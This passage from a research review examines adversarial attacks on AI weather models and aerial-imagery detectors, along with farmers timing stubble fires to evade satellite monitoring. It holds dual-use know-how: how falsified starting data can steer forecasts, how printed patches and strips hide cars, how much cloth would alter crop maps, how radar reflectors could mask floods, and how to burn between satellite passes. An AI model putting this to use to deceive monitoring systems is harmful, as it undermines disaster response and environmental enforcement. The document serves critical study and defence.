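In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked FourCastNet, which predicts 20 weather variables. They tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the conditions expected after 120 hours. When they could change all the variables, the predicted temperatures were closer to the false target than to the real weather. The results were similar when they changed only the temperature near the ground.

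Arif and colleagues then restricted the changes to a region around South America. The forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes information from neighbouring areas and so dilutes a local change. The study shows single examples and gives no success rate.

Random noise affects this family of models much less. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) found that a later version mostly preserved large weather patterns when its starting data were noisy, though it lost finer detail and could misjudge the strength of extreme events.

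Arif and colleagues report that their changes were smaller than noise that FourCastNet tolerates, at about 57% of the noise's size for the worldwide temperature attack and 11% for the regional one. These figures compare total sizes, and the noise affected all 20 variables everywhere. The worldwide attack changed only one variable, so each value it touched changed by about 2.5 times as much as under the noise. For the regional attack, the factor was nearly two if it also changed only temperature, as the description suggests.

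The three studies differ most in the size of the changes and in how they measured success.

| | Imgrund and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Arif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GenCast | GraphCast and a cyclone tracker | FourCastNet |
| Knowledge of the model | complete | complete for GraphCast, outputs only for the tracker | complete |
| Data altered | two starting grids | two starting grids | one starting grid |
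| Size of change | typically up to 7% of the normal error | up to 3 standard deviations per value | typically 0.6 to 0.8 standard deviations where altered |
| Length of forecast | 2 days | 9.5 days | 1 day |
| Success | average effect passed all three thresholds | 65% of target tracks, by a lenient score | single examples, regional target missed |

The three studies measured the size of their changes on different scales. Imgrund and colleagues compared them with the error in the starting grid, while the other two studies compared them with the natural variation of the weather, which is far larger. Temperature varies by tens of degrees between the tropics and the poles, so even half a standard deviation can be a large error for one place. The GenCast attack was therefore the hardest to notice if judged by size, and it is the strongest evidence that an AI weather model can fail on nearly correct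 data.

*FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) had already shown another way to steer forecasts for chosen places. The method separates the data into patterns of different scales in space and time, and sets a separate limit on how much each can be changed.

### Would the changes survive data assimilation?

None of the three main studies tested whether falsified measurements would survive data assimilation. They all altered the finished grids of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather in which assimilation is already complete. A real attacker would have to falsify measurements so that the desired pattern remained after the assimilation system had merged them with the background forecast and thousands of other sources.

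Imgrund and colleagues reply that their budget already allows for this, because it is small and permits only changes that average to zero. They add that their statistical check was stronger than real quality control. These replies address whether the changes are small enough to go unnoticed, but don't show that one satellite could produce the right pattern in 5 million values, many of which it doesn't measure directly.

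Timing may be an even greater obstacle. The attack calculates its changes from the finished grid, which doesn't exist until the weather service has received the satellite's data. The attacker would have to predict the grid and hope that the changes still worked on the real one. The calculation itself took Ueyama and colleagues only about 14 seconds per event for their version of the attack.

Weather services also replace their forecasts regularly. If a false storm appears in one forecast and is gone from the next, officials may never act on it, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying data. Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that regular updates could also help the attacker. Each background forecast carries information from earlier data into the next grid, so many tiny changes might build up over several days. The team left this possibility for later research.

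Models that forecast directly from observations would remove part of the obstacle. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains that these models no longer depend on grids made by data assimilation. Imgrund and colleagues warn that an attacker with a copy of such a model could calculate which individual readings to change. An experiment on GraphDOP or Aardvark that let the attacker alter readings from only one satellite would be much more realistic than any of these three.

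### Would other models disagree?

Ueyama and colleagues reran the GenCast attack on all 219 cases of extreme rain they found in data for 2022. Their version changed only temperature and wind in a single grid, 12 hours before the rain instead of two days. It reduced the predicted rain in the target regions by 95% and brought every grid point below the threshold for an extreme event. Despite the differences between the attacks, the result confirms that GenCast's weakness isn't limited to the few disasters in the original study.

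The researchers then gave the altered data to GraphCast. In the three examples they show, its forecast also lost much of the rain over India and Brazil, but over Japan it did not lose enough for the attack to succeed. Checking a forecast against a second AI model can therefore expose some attacks, but others may mislead both models.

A physics-based model might be a better check. In the GenCast forecasts, rain sometimes vanished without increasing anywhere nearby, which Ueyama and colleagues consider unrealistic. They explain that changes that don't fit the balance between wind, pressure and temperature may fade quickly in a physics-based model. They did not test this, and physics-based models may still be vulnerable. They cite research that uses such models to look for small changes that could weaken real storms. Gradients for those models take a lot of work to build and maintain, according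 to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, whereas AI models provide them with almost no extra work.

Imgrund and colleagues considered running a physics-based model whenever the AI predicts an extreme event. They object that this would miss a storm hidden by an attack, because a calm forecast would never trigger the check. A disagreement between the models would not prove an attack either, since AI models sometimes predict extreme events earlier and more accurately. The first objection applies only if the physics-based model runs on demand. Regular comparison should be feasible at ECMWF, because its AI system gets its starting grids from an assimilation system built on a physics-based model. However, both forecasts would start from the same altered grid, so the comparison helps only if the physics-based model reacts differently to the alteration.

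### Who could alter a satellite's data?

A government or agency that operates a weather satellite could falsify its data without breaking into any system. Other attackers would need an insider, access to the ground station or the satellite's software, or a forged radio signal, as described earlier for Earth-observation satellites. Imgrund and colleagues consider the attack too difficult for ordinary criminals but within reach of states.

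Satellites supply about 90% of the data that weather services assimilate. Imgrund and colleagues count 49 contributing satellites from US agencies, 14 from European agencies and 3 from Chinese agencies. They took the count from the documentation for ERA5, which covers decades of weather, so it may include satellites that no longer work. If fewer satellites are in service, each would have more influence on the starting grid, which would help an attacker who controls one.

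Cuts to other observations could have the same effect. In the thermometer example, a false reading has about 1% of the influence when there are 99 genuine ones, but about 9% when there are nine. Mother Jones reports that staff shortages have forced the US National Weather Service to launch fewer weather balloons, though a spokesperson for the service dismissed claims of missing data as misinformation.

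The attacker also needs a copy of the model. Imgrund and colleagues consider this realistic because developers have published many leading models. Keeping a model private would slow an attacker down. A service that issues a forecast every 12 hours would take about 500 days to answer 1,000 trial inputs, and the attacker would have to get each input into the real data. The attacker could use a public model in place of the private one, but the mixed results on GraphCast suggest this would only sometimes work.

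Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying the large-scale use of AI weather models unless weather services can fully trust their data sources. Using only trusted satellites would make a service's daily forecasts somewhat less accurate, to protect against an attack that no one has yet run through a real assimilation system. Testing the attack on such a system with falsified data from one satellite would show whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile.

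## Experiments with physical objects and real cameras

An attacker who can only place an object in the scene has much less control over the image than one who can edit the file. The number of pixels the object covers largely determines how much of a digital attack's effect carries over to a real scene.

### How many pixels a square metre covers

If each pixel is g metres wide, a square with sides of s metres covers (s/g)² pixels. A 1-metre square therefore covers about 11 pixels at a ground sampling distance of 0.3 metres, a ninth of a pixel at 3 metres and a hundredth of a pixel at 10 metres. The ground sampling distances of monitoring systems span an even wider range.

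| Images | Typical use | Pixel width | Pixels covered by 1 m² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-flying drone | crop scouting, damage inspection | about 2 cm | 2,500 |
| Sharpest commercial satellites | damage assessment | 0.3 m | 11 |
| PlanetScope satellites | forest and crop monitoring | about 3 m | 1/9 |
| Sentinel-2, sharpest bands | crop and land-cover maps | 10 m | 1/100 |
| Global Flood Monitoring | flood maps | 20 m | 1/400 |
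| Landsat | land-use change | 30 m | 1/900 |
| Terra and Aqua, fire detection | fire alerts | 1 km | 1/1,000,000 |

When an object is smaller than a pixel, its pattern disappears and only its average colour affects the pixel's value. If the object fills a fraction *a* of the pixel and differs from its surroundings by Δ, it changes that value by *a* · Δ. For example, if a pale sheet is 0.5 brighter than the ground on a scale from 0 to 1, one square metre of it changes a 10-metre pixel by 0.005. This is slightly more than one level in an image with 256 brightness levels.

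A pattern needs even more space than a plain sheet because each of its squares must fill at least one pixel. A simple design of 10 by 10 squares has to be 3 metres wide for a satellite with 0.3-metre pixels and 100 metres wide for Sentinel-2. Printed patterns are therefore mainly a concern for drones, aircraft and the highest-resolution satellites.

### Printed patterns on and around cars

In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) reported one of the first such attacks to use real objects and an overhead camera. They tried to hide three cars from YOLOv3, a detector they had retrained on aerial photographs of cars. They filmed from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

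One design was an A0 sheet (1 square metre) on the car's roof. The other was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, on the ground around the car. An attacker could lay the strips around a parking space in advance and then drive the car into it.

The team knew the model's internals and adjusted the colours of the pattern P to minimise

L(P) = highest objectness score + δ · NPS(P) + γ · TV(P)

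The objectness score is the detector's confidence, from 0 to 1, that a box contains an object. NPS penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce, and TV penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. δ and γ are the weights of these penalties. During the search, a program pasted the pattern into hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park at roughly its real size, and randomly varied its size, angle, brightness and contrast. The attacker therefore had to photograph the site from above beforehand.

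The table gives the average score with the pattern as a percentage of the average score without it. A lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Place and car | Roof, parked in sun | Roof, parked in shade | Roof, moving | Strips, parked in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | 25.1 | 25.5 | 34.3 | 42.9 |
| Street, white | 28.5 | 19.7 | 28.6 | 74.8 |
| Car park, grey | 50.9 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
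| Car park, white | 74.6 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Car park, blue | not tested | 20.8 | not tested | not tested |

The roof patch worked well on the street in sun and shade, but much less well on the grey and white cars in the car park. In computer tests, however, the car-park patches had lowered scores by 88% on average, compared with 71% for the street patches. The greater height may have weakened them, but the camera, the scene and the patch were also different.

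The detector can still find a car whose score has dropped. If a car normally scores 0.9 and keeps 74.6% of that, its score is 0.67, which is above the team's detection threshold of 0.5.

The filmed test also had no random pattern for comparison. On the computer, a random roof pattern lowered scores by 29% on the street and 51% in the car park. The real patches lowered the scores of the white and grey cars in the car park by only 25% and 49%, so a random print might have worked just as well there. The street results are much more convincing, because the reductions of 66% to 80% were more than twice the 29% from the random pattern.

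At 25 frames a second, the 5,783 frames with patches make up less than four minutes of video, and they show only three cars. Frames from the same few seconds are nearly identical, so having thousands of them is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on other cars or on other days.

### A patch that failed in every frame

A team mostly from RAND, a US research organisation, got the opposite result. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested printed patches on a desert property in California. A drone followed a Jeep in 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres). The team fixed patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route, but found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

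The same patches had worked when they were added to images digitally. The smaller patch lowered the accuracy score (mAP) of a detector trained on aerial photographs of cars from 0.45 to 0.19, while a random pattern of the same size lowered it only to 0.40. The larger patch lowered it to 0.00. The digital attack also worked on the desert images, so the unfamiliar landscape does not explain why the physical patches failed.

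Unlike the patches in the car experiment, these were meant to fill their own area with false detections and make the detector miss real objects nearby. Fixing one to the Jeep was a convenient test but a poor way to hide the vehicle, because even a successful patch would have produced detections on top of it.

### Why the two tests disagree

The experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Du and colleagues | Hartnett and colleagues |
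|---|---|---|
| Camera height | 40 m and 60 m | mostly 122 m, sometimes lower |
| Largest single sheet | 1.2 by 0.8 m | 1.2 by 1.2 m |
| Material | coated paper | matte paper, office paper and fabric paper |
| Light | sun and shade | strong sun, with glare and dust |
| Detector | one version of YOLOv3 | four versions of Faster R-CNN |
| Images used for the design | the same street or car park | public datasets from other places |
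| Size during design | roughly the printed size | about 40 times the printed width for one patch |
| Measure of success | average change in score | visible effect on detections |

Size is the most likely explanation. The team designed one of the RAND patches on satellite images with 0.3-metre pixels. The patch was 160 pixels wide, so it represented a square 48 metres wide, but the team printed it only 1.2 metres wide. Printing it at its intended size would have taken about 2,300 A0 sheets.

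Hartnett and colleagues suspected this problem and tested for it on a computer. In one example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size cancelled the attack completely. They had designed one patch to tolerate changes between half and double its size, but it did no better in the desert. That range was far too narrow for a fortyfold difference. The car experiment avoided most of this problem by using the real size from the start.

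Camera height alone can't explain the failure, since the drone sometimes came close to the Jeep and the patches still didn't work. Poor printing is an unlikely cause, because close-up phone pictures of the printed sheets produced false detections, while a picture of a blank white wall produced none. But a phone picture of several patches attached to the Jeep produced no false detections inside the patches, which suggests that scale or lighting was the cause.

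The detectors make the comparison harder. The version trained on satellite images had an mAP of only 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the basic model that the dataset's organisers supplied, and it labelled the Jeep a "haul truck". A patch's effect is difficult to judge on a model that makes so many mistakes without one. The measures of success also differ. A fall in score from 0.9 to 0.7 would count as partial success in the car experiment but might not be visible in the desert videos.

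Both teams drew broader conclusions than their tests support. Du and colleagues call physical attacks a realistic threat to aerial detectors, but they filmed from no higher than 60 metres. Hartnett and colleagues conclude that such attacks are not a major threat to overhead detection, but the mismatch in size made their patches unlikely to work. A better test would be to film a patch designed at its printed size, next to a random print, from steadily greater heights until the patch stopped working.

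The RAND team's more lasting objection is that the patch should also have to outperform ordinary camouflage. Someone can hide a car under a tarpaulin without knowing anything about the detector. Neither experiment compared the two methods. A patch has a clear advantage only if it hides the car from the detector and looks less suspicious to people than a tarpaulin.

### The 2026 study of transfer from computer to camera

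Woo and Lee (2026) returned to the same question in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, published in June. They again attacked YOLOv3 with full knowledge of the model, and added a third design with strips on only two sides of the car. Their computer results are new, but all 11 scores and the frame counts from the camera tests match those of the 2021 experiment, which the results table cites, so the study adds no evidence from new flights.

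Together, the new computer results and the old footage show how badly a simulation can predict which design will work:

| Design | Reduction in score on the computer | Reduction in score on film, street |
|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | 73% | 66–80% |
| Strips on three sides | 86% | 25–57% |
| Strips on two sides | 67% | not tested |

The strips were the most effective design in digital tests but the least effective when filmed. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the strips must be correctly positioned relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. A small parking error, a different viewing angle or a partly covered strip could disrupt the arrangement.

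The new tests also measured mAP, which better reflects the overall harm to detection. The detector scored 56.2% on unaltered images, 6.0% with the designed roof patches and 20.0% with random roof patterns. Most of the drop therefore came from putting any pattern on the roof, although the designed pattern clearly made it worse.

Preparing patches for bad weather helps an attacker by one measure but not by another. Woo and Lee designed some patches on images with simulated rain, snow, fog and other changes. These patches lowered mAP more than the others in all six comparisons. With roof patches and normal images, for example, mAP fell to 4.1% with weather preparation and 6.0% without it. An attacker who wants cars to go undetected might therefore benefit from the preparation. Woo and Lee conclude that it did not help, because those patches lowered confidence scores less.

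Simulated weather reduced the detector's mAP on images without patches from 56.2% to 34.2%. An agency that detects fewer cars on a foggy day should therefore consider fog as the cause before suspecting an attack.

Distance may weaken patches by blurring them. In another computer test, Woo and Lee created increasingly smooth versions of one design. The average effect on scores fell from about 80% to 47% as the design approached a single colour. This is only suggestive evidence about blurring, because they designed each pattern to be smooth instead of blurring a finished one. According to the same study, researchers have since tried to make digital patches resemble their printed versions more closely (2024) and to achieve the same effect with less patch area (2025).

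### Model aircraft and newer detectors

Some "physical" tests are less demanding than a flight over real targets. For *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), Lian, Mei and colleagues photographed printed patches and pasted the photographs onto aircraft in existing aerial images. This tests how printing and photography change the colours, but not whether a distant camera would still record the pattern. In some of the examples shown, the detector's predicted probability for the aircraft fell from nearly 1 to 0.

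The team also filmed model aircraft from several angles and distances. Models are a cheap way to test perspective, and the patches hid most of them in the examples. But a nearby camera doesn't film through hundreds of kilometres of air, and the test didn't measure the success rate for full-size aircraft.

The computer part of the study suggests that the older detector in the car experiment may have been fairly easy to fool. Its authors set each detector's performance on unaltered images at 100% and measured how much remained when the attacker knew the model:

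| Detector | Random pattern on the aircraft | Designed patch on the aircraft | Designed patch beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

A patch on the aircraft almost disabled YOLOv2 but had much less effect on the newer YOLOv5n and Swin Transformer. For those two, the patch beside the aircraft worked better. This could matter for land monitoring, where an attacker may be able to alter the ground around a target but not the target itself. However, the car experiment suggests that patterns placed beside a target lose the most effectiveness between digital tests and the physical world.

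### Clouds and fog that exist only in software

A cloud would cover many more pixels than a sheet of paper and would not look suspicious. Researchers have therefore designed adversarial weather, but they made it on a computer. In 2024, Sun and colleagues published an attack on models that pick out the most prominent object in an aerial image. The attack changes the image's exposure and adds a cloud-like perturbation. According to *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, the altered images still contain noticeably unnatural noise.

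That paper presents a more realistic-looking version, FogFool, from April 2026. A program adds up six layers of smooth random patterns, each finer and fainter than the last, to produce something that resembles fog. It then blends this fog F with the original image x:

x′ = 0.6 F + 0.4 x

Most models kept more than 90% of their normal accuracy in ordinary fog of this strength. The attack then adjusts the fog in 20 small steps that follow the model's gradient. These steps can change a pixel in the final image by only about 10 of 255 brightness levels, but they raised the average success rate to 96.8% on UCM and almost 100% on NWPU, a larger set of aerial images.

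The fog also misled models that the attacker had not used to design it, with average success rates of 51.6% on UCM and 83.7% on NWPU, compared with 50.6% and 76.3% for the best of the other methods. Ordinary fog could account for some of the errors, and these figures don't separate its effect from that of the adjustment.

The experiment used no real fog or smoke, and it's hard to see how anyone could reproduce the attack in real air. The program adjusts every pixel separately and smooths the result only over about one pixel, or roughly 30 centimetres on the ground in the UCM images. An attacker would have to control the density of the fog at nearly that scale when the camera records the scene. A light breeze of 2 metres per second would move the pattern by about six pixels in one second.

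Ordinary image processing can also make the attack much less effective. Strong JPEG compression reduced its success rate against ResNet-50 from 96.6% to 30.1%, but with a smoothing filter, the rate against DenseNet-121 was still 68.3%.

Someone who only wants to block the view doesn't need a calculated pattern. They can use thick smoke, which hides the ground from any optical model, or wait for a cloudy day, although radar can penetrate both smoke and clouds.

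### From cars to fields, forest edges and flooded streets

Nearly all these experiments concern cars and aircraft. Hiding a cleared forest is a different task from hiding a car, because it requires changing the labels of many pixels rather than lowering one detection score. The results therefore apply most directly to drones and aircraft that look for particular objects, such as vehicles after a disaster. There seems to be no published field test in which someone altered a landscape to cause errors in a crop, forest or flood map.

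#### A field

A field is large enough to contain a pattern that a satellite can record. Suppose an attacker lays cloth across a field to change every pixel by 16/255, the budget in several of the computer experiments on land use. If the cloth is 0.5 brighter than the crop, it has to cover about an eighth of each pixel:

(16/255) / 0.5 ≈ 0.125

That is 1,250 square metres of cloth per hectare. The smaller budget of 2/255 in the change-detection experiments would require about 160 square metres. The share of the ground that must be covered is the same at any resolution, so coarse pixels protect against one small object but not against many spread over the whole field.

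However, those attacks raised some values and lowered others, whereas pale cloth mostly makes pixels brighter. The position of the satellite's pixels is another obstacle. If an attacker laid out a chequerboard of pale and dark squares one pixel wide, a sideways shift of half a pixel would turn the whole pattern grey. A reliable pattern would need squares several pixels wide, which gives the attacker far fewer choices.

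Farmers already change many pixels in satellite images when they mow, irrigate or cover the soil with plastic film. They could use these methods to affect a crop map without drawing attention, but each one changes the land as well as its image. A researcher could test the idea safely by laying cloth in a calculated pattern on an experimental field before a satellite pass and checking whether the crop label changes. Repeating the test with the same amount of cloth arranged at random would show whether the pattern made a difference.

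#### A forest edge

Large pixels can hide a clearing at a forest edge even without an adversarial pattern. Suppose a map with 10-metre pixels labels a pixel as forest if trees cover at least half of it. If the pixels line up with the edge, someone could clear a strip almost 5 metres wide without changing any labels. Along 1 kilometre of edge, that is nearly half a hectare. Sharper images would reveal the strip, but making the model more resistant to adversarial examples would not.

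A large clearing would be much harder to hide. A 1-hectare clearing fills 100 Sentinel-2 pixels or 11 Landsat pixels, and a patch in one corner would have to change the labels of pixels it doesn't cover. Digital tests with patches beside aircraft show that this is possible when a model uses the surroundings, but detecting an aircraft is a different task from labelling bare ground.

#### A flooded street

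A street 8 metres wide is narrower than one pixel of the Global Flood Monitoring service, so the service could miss a flood there even without an attack. In a satellite image with 0.3-metre pixels, the same street is about 27 pixels wide, which leaves room for a printed pattern. But a pattern laid on the road before the flood would end up under water or float away, so the attacker would have to install it during the flood or put it on something taller, such as a roof.

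Most printed ink would not show up in a radar image, because radar responds to a surface's shape, roughness and electrical properties, not its colour. A metal corner reflector about a metre across, however, can return a stronger echo than a 20-metre pixel of farmland, which is why engineers use such reflectors to calibrate radar satellites. Since flooded ground normally looks dark on radar, a reflector could make one wet pixel look dry. Hiding a square kilometre of floodwater this way could take a reflector in each of its 2,500 pixels, and the unnatural grid of bright points would be easy to notice.

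## Documented attempts to mislead monitoring and disaster response

The best-documented way of evading an environmental monitoring system is to act when its satellites are not overhead. In the Indian states of Punjab and Haryana, farmers burn the straw left over from the rice harvest, and officials use satellites to find the fires and fine the farmers. Since about 2022, burning has moved to hours between the passes of the satellites used for the official count. It is less certain how much of the reported fall in burning comes from this shift, and how many farmers changed their timing to avoid detection.

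Farmers have little time to clear their fields before sowing wheat, and burning is the quickest and cheapest way. The smoke adds to Delhi's winter smog. The fine is now 5,000 to 30,000 rupees per fire, depending on the size of the farm, according to The New Indian Express' *Punjab to deploy drones for real-time monitoring of stubble-burning incidents*. The authorities can also open a police case or mark the farmer's land record, which blocks the sale or mortgage of the land. Waiting until late afternoon to burn is a minor inconvenience compared with these penalties.

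### When the satellites pass

The official count relies mainly on three polar-orbiting satellites. Terra and Aqua carry the MODIS sensor, which has 1-kilometre pixels, and Suomi-NPP carries VIIRS, which has 375-metre pixels. Terra has traditionally passed over the region at about 10:30 am and the other two at about 1:30 pm, according to NDTV (2026). All three pass again about twelve hours later.

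A fire lit at time s that burns for d hours is visible to a satellite passing at time T only if

s ≤ T < s + d

A two-hour fire lit at 12:30 pm is still burning at 1:30 pm, but a fire lit at 5 pm would have to last five and a half hours for Terra to detect it at 10:30 pm. Hiren Jethva, an atmospheric scientist at Morgan State University and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, told NDTV that these fires typically last a few hours, six at most. The night passes therefore miss most fires lit in the late afternoon.

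The detection software compares two infrared wavelengths and doesn't need a neural network. *Timing the Flames* (Jethva, 2026) used 3.8 and 11.2 micrometres. By the standard formula for heat radiation, ground at 527 °C gives off about 2,700 times as much radiation at 3.8 micrometres as ground at 27 °C, but only about 18 times as much at 11.2. Without reflected sunlight, a fire at that temperature filling a thousandth of a pixel makes the pixel nearly four times as bright at the shorter wavelength and less than 2% brighter at the longer one.

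When farmers light a fire after 1:30 pm, the algorithm correctly reports no fire at 1:30 pm because the field is not yet burning. The error arises when people treat a count taken at a few fixed times as the total for the day, so the farmers' timing misleads the users of the count, not an AI model.

### The move to late afternoon

Geostationary satellites observe the region all day, so they can show when the fires start. Scientists at the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) used the European Meteosat satellites, which supply an image every 15 minutes. They found that burning peaked at 1:30 pm in 2020 and at 5 pm in 2024, according to The Tribune's *Farmers shift stubble-burning time to dodge satellite tracking*. Using a South Korean satellite that takes an image every ten minutes, Jethva found the same gradual shift, beginning in 2022. He told NASA that most of the fires now occur between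 4 pm and 6 pm.

The Indian think tank iFOREST found that only 3% of large farm fires in Punjab occurred after 3 pm in 2021, but more than 90% did in 2024 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Farmers delaying fires to evade detection, as burnt area shrinks’*. In Haryana, most large fires have occurred after 3 pm since 2019.

These studies are not all independent, since iFOREST also used Meteosat data for the timing. But they are consistent with data from the South Korean satellite and from India's INSAT-3DS, which recorded a peak at around 5 pm. Shaastra's *No smoke without fire* (2026) also describes ground evidence from a Japanese-led project that placed 30 low-cost air sensors in rural Punjab, Haryana and Delhi. The sensors' high readings in 2024 didn't fit the sharp fall in satellite fire counts. When the researchers moved the peak of burning in their computer model from the afternoon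 to 6:30 pm, the model matched the sensor readings much better.

The main weakness of the geostationary data is their coarse resolution. Over northwestern India, the South Korean satellite's pixels are about 4 kilometres wide, and each covers the area of more than 100 VIIRS pixels. The satellite can miss small fires, so the percentages describe large fires and may differ for small ones.

### Fewer fires or later fires

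Burning seems to have declined, but by much less than the official count suggests. iFOREST used Sentinel-2 images to map the blackened fields after the fires, a method that works whatever time the fires burned. The table compares its results with the official counts, which come from Hindustan Times' *Punjab logs 41% rise in stubble fires as monitoring period ends* (2026) and Down To Earth's *Punjab, Madhya Pradesh account for 70 per cent of stubble-burning cases*.

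| State and measure | Base year | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab, official fire count | 71,304 (2021) | 5,114 | −93% |
| Punjab, official fire count | 49,922 (2022) | 5,114 | −90% |
| Punjab, burnt area | 31,447 km² (2022) | about 20,000 km² | −37% |
| Haryana, official fire count | 4,202 (2020) | 662 | −84% |
| Haryana, burnt area | 11,633 km² (2019) | 8,812 km² | −24% |

For Punjab, 2022 data allow a direct comparison: the fire count fell by 90% and the burnt area by 37%. For 2020, Down To Earth gives 83,002 fires in Punjab and Hindustan Times gives 76,929, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

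A rough calculation shows that the later hour could explain most of the fall. Suppose the official count includes only fires before 3 pm, and their share drops from 97% to 10%. If the number of fires stayed the same, the count would fall by

1 − 0.10 / 0.97 ≈ 90%

If burning also fell by 37%, the count would fall by about 94%, close to the 93% fall in Punjab's official count between 2021 and 2025. The match is partly luck, because the shares refer only to large fires and the fall in burnt area is measured from 2022. But a modest real decline in burning and a change in the time of day are together enough to produce the official figures.

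The geostationary counts suggest an even smaller decline. The ISRO scientists found that VIIRS counts fell by 18,883 a year from 2020 to 2024, while the Meteosat count rose by 43 a year, practically no change. In Jethva's analysis for NASA, the two states had more fires in 2025 than in 2019, 2020 or 2024, whereas the official count for 2025 was about 93% below that for 2020. However, a geostationary satellite's large pixel may register one fire whether two or ten fields in it are burning, so a flat count is compatible with some real decline. A trend over five seasons is also uncertain.

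The burnt-area maps also contain errors. Mukherjee's *77% of Haryana farmers admit evening stubble burning to evade satellites* cites an assessment by the Delhi research organisation CEEW that found the Sentinel-2 method detects only 59% of burnt fields. The satellites return about every five days, and a farmer may plough the field in between. If more farmers now plough straight after burning, the mapped area would shrink even if they burned as much as before. The absolute figures also look doubtful, since 31,447 square kilometres is about 62% of Punjab and would mean that farmers burned nearly every rice field in the state.

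Satellites missed many fires even before the timing changed. CEEW bought high-resolution images of 74 square kilometres of Punjab's Sangrur district from two days in November 2020. They showed 169 fires, according to Shaastra, while VIIRS recorded seven and MODIS none. Small fires and infrequent passes can cause a large undercount without any evasion. But a constant undercount can't explain why the official count fell so much faster than the burnt area.

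Smog is a poor way to settle the question because it also comes from traffic, industry and household fires, and the wind determines where it collects. Jethva points out that satellites recorded more haze over the region while the fire counts fell. On 8 November 2026, officials counted 1,152 fires in Punjab, and burning contributed about 5% of Delhi's fine-particle pollution. Six days later, they counted 80 fires in three states, and burning contributed 13%. *Farm fires fall on paper, but are satellites missing evening-hour burning?* (Mukherjee, 2026) attributes such mismatches largely to wind and the time smoke takes to travel.

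### Did farmers intend to evade the satellites?

The ISRO scientists inferred a motive from the pattern of burning, since an infrared image shows when a field burned but not why the farmer chose that hour. As the peak moved later, the hours of burning also became fewer, "suggesting an informed adjustment by farmers", according to the scientists, quoted in ThePrint's *Are farm fires going uncounted?*

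The dates fit this explanation in Punjab. In August 2021 the Commission for Air Quality Management (CAQM), the government body responsible for air quality around Delhi, adopted a standard method of counting fires with MODIS and VIIRS, and the shift began the next year. But in Haryana, iFOREST dates the shift to 2019, two years before the standard method. Farmers there may have been avoiding earlier satellite monitoring or had another reason.

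Farmers may be burning later to avoid inspectors, since a fire after office hours is also harder for officials on the ground to catch. The time straw takes to dry during the day doesn't by itself explain a shift of three and a half hours in four years, because straw dried during the day in 2020 too. A change in harvesting routines might explain it, since a farmer who finishes harvesting in the afternoon may burn the straw straight away. Comparing harvest times with fire times on the same farms would test this.

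Farmers' own statements are better evidence of intent. CEEW surveyed 1,588 farmers in 144 villages in Haryana between January and March 2026. According to Mukherjee's October article, about 77% agreed that burning between 4 pm and 8 pm was common and was done to avoid satellites. They were describing farmers in general, and only 6% admitted to burning straw themselves. CEEW considers the 6% figure too low because farmers fear penalties and disapproval.

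Mukherjee's November article describes the 77% differently, as a share of the farmers who burned straw. The figure represents about 1,220 people if it applies to everyone surveyed, but only about 73 if it applies to the 6% who admitted burning. NDTV reported that just 26% of those surveyed said farmers in their own village still burned straw, so the 77% who spoke of evening burning must include many who were describing other villages or earlier years, or repeating what they had heard. The survey supports the claim that evasion is widely known, but it doesn't measure how many farmers practise it.

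ThePrint has also documented farmers timing their fires to avoid detection. Umendra Dutt, who runs a farming organisation in Punjab, told Mukherjee that the government and the police know about the evening fires. These accounts and the pattern in the satellite data make it very likely that some farmers are deliberately evading the satellites, but the share who do so is unknown.

In 2024, Ravindra Khaiwal, an environmental health researcher in Chandigarh, rejected as unsubstantiated the claim that farmers were burning after 2 pm to evade satellites. He said that satellites detected more than 95% of the fires on morning passes and few on evening ones. He thought better enforcement and alternatives to burning had probably caused the decline in fires.

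His percentage covers only the fires that the satellites detected, so it cannot settle the matter. If no satellite passes at 5 pm, a fire that burns from 4 pm to 7 pm is missing from both the morning and the evening figures. The geostationary data published since then are also inconsistent with his claim about timing. He may well be right about the causes of the real decline. According to Mukherjee, Punjab now has about 160,000 machines for managing crop residue and Haryana has about 110,000. In the CEEW survey, 39% of farmers used straw as fodder, 38% sold it or removed it in bales, and 32% worked it into the soil. These alternatives could plausibly explain the smaller burnt area.

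### Rival counts in 2026

In 2026 the official count of fires in Punjab rose for the first time in six years, to 7,206 between 15 September and 30 November. That was 41% more than in 2025 but, as the CAQM pointed out, still 89.9% below 2021. In Haryana the count fell again, from 662 to 362.

Jethva gave NDTV an estimate of 27,000 fires in Punjab between 1 October and 5 November. That is about six times the official count of 4,459, even though the official count started two weeks earlier and ended three days later. He also put the total for Punjab and Haryana at 34,000 by 9 November. Some comparisons set this figure against the 4,459, which is less fair because the official count covers only Punjab.

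His estimate relies on the drifting orbit of the ageing Aqua satellite, which now passes over northern India at about 4 pm instead of 1:30 pm and can detect fires that it used to miss. Jethva counted the detections from Aqua's MODIS sensor and converted them into the number that VIIRS, which has finer pixels, would have recorded. About seven VIIRS pixels fit into one MODIS pixel, so the result depends heavily on the conversion. In his study, Jethva found that Aqua still missed many fires around and after 4 pm, which would make even 27,000 too low.

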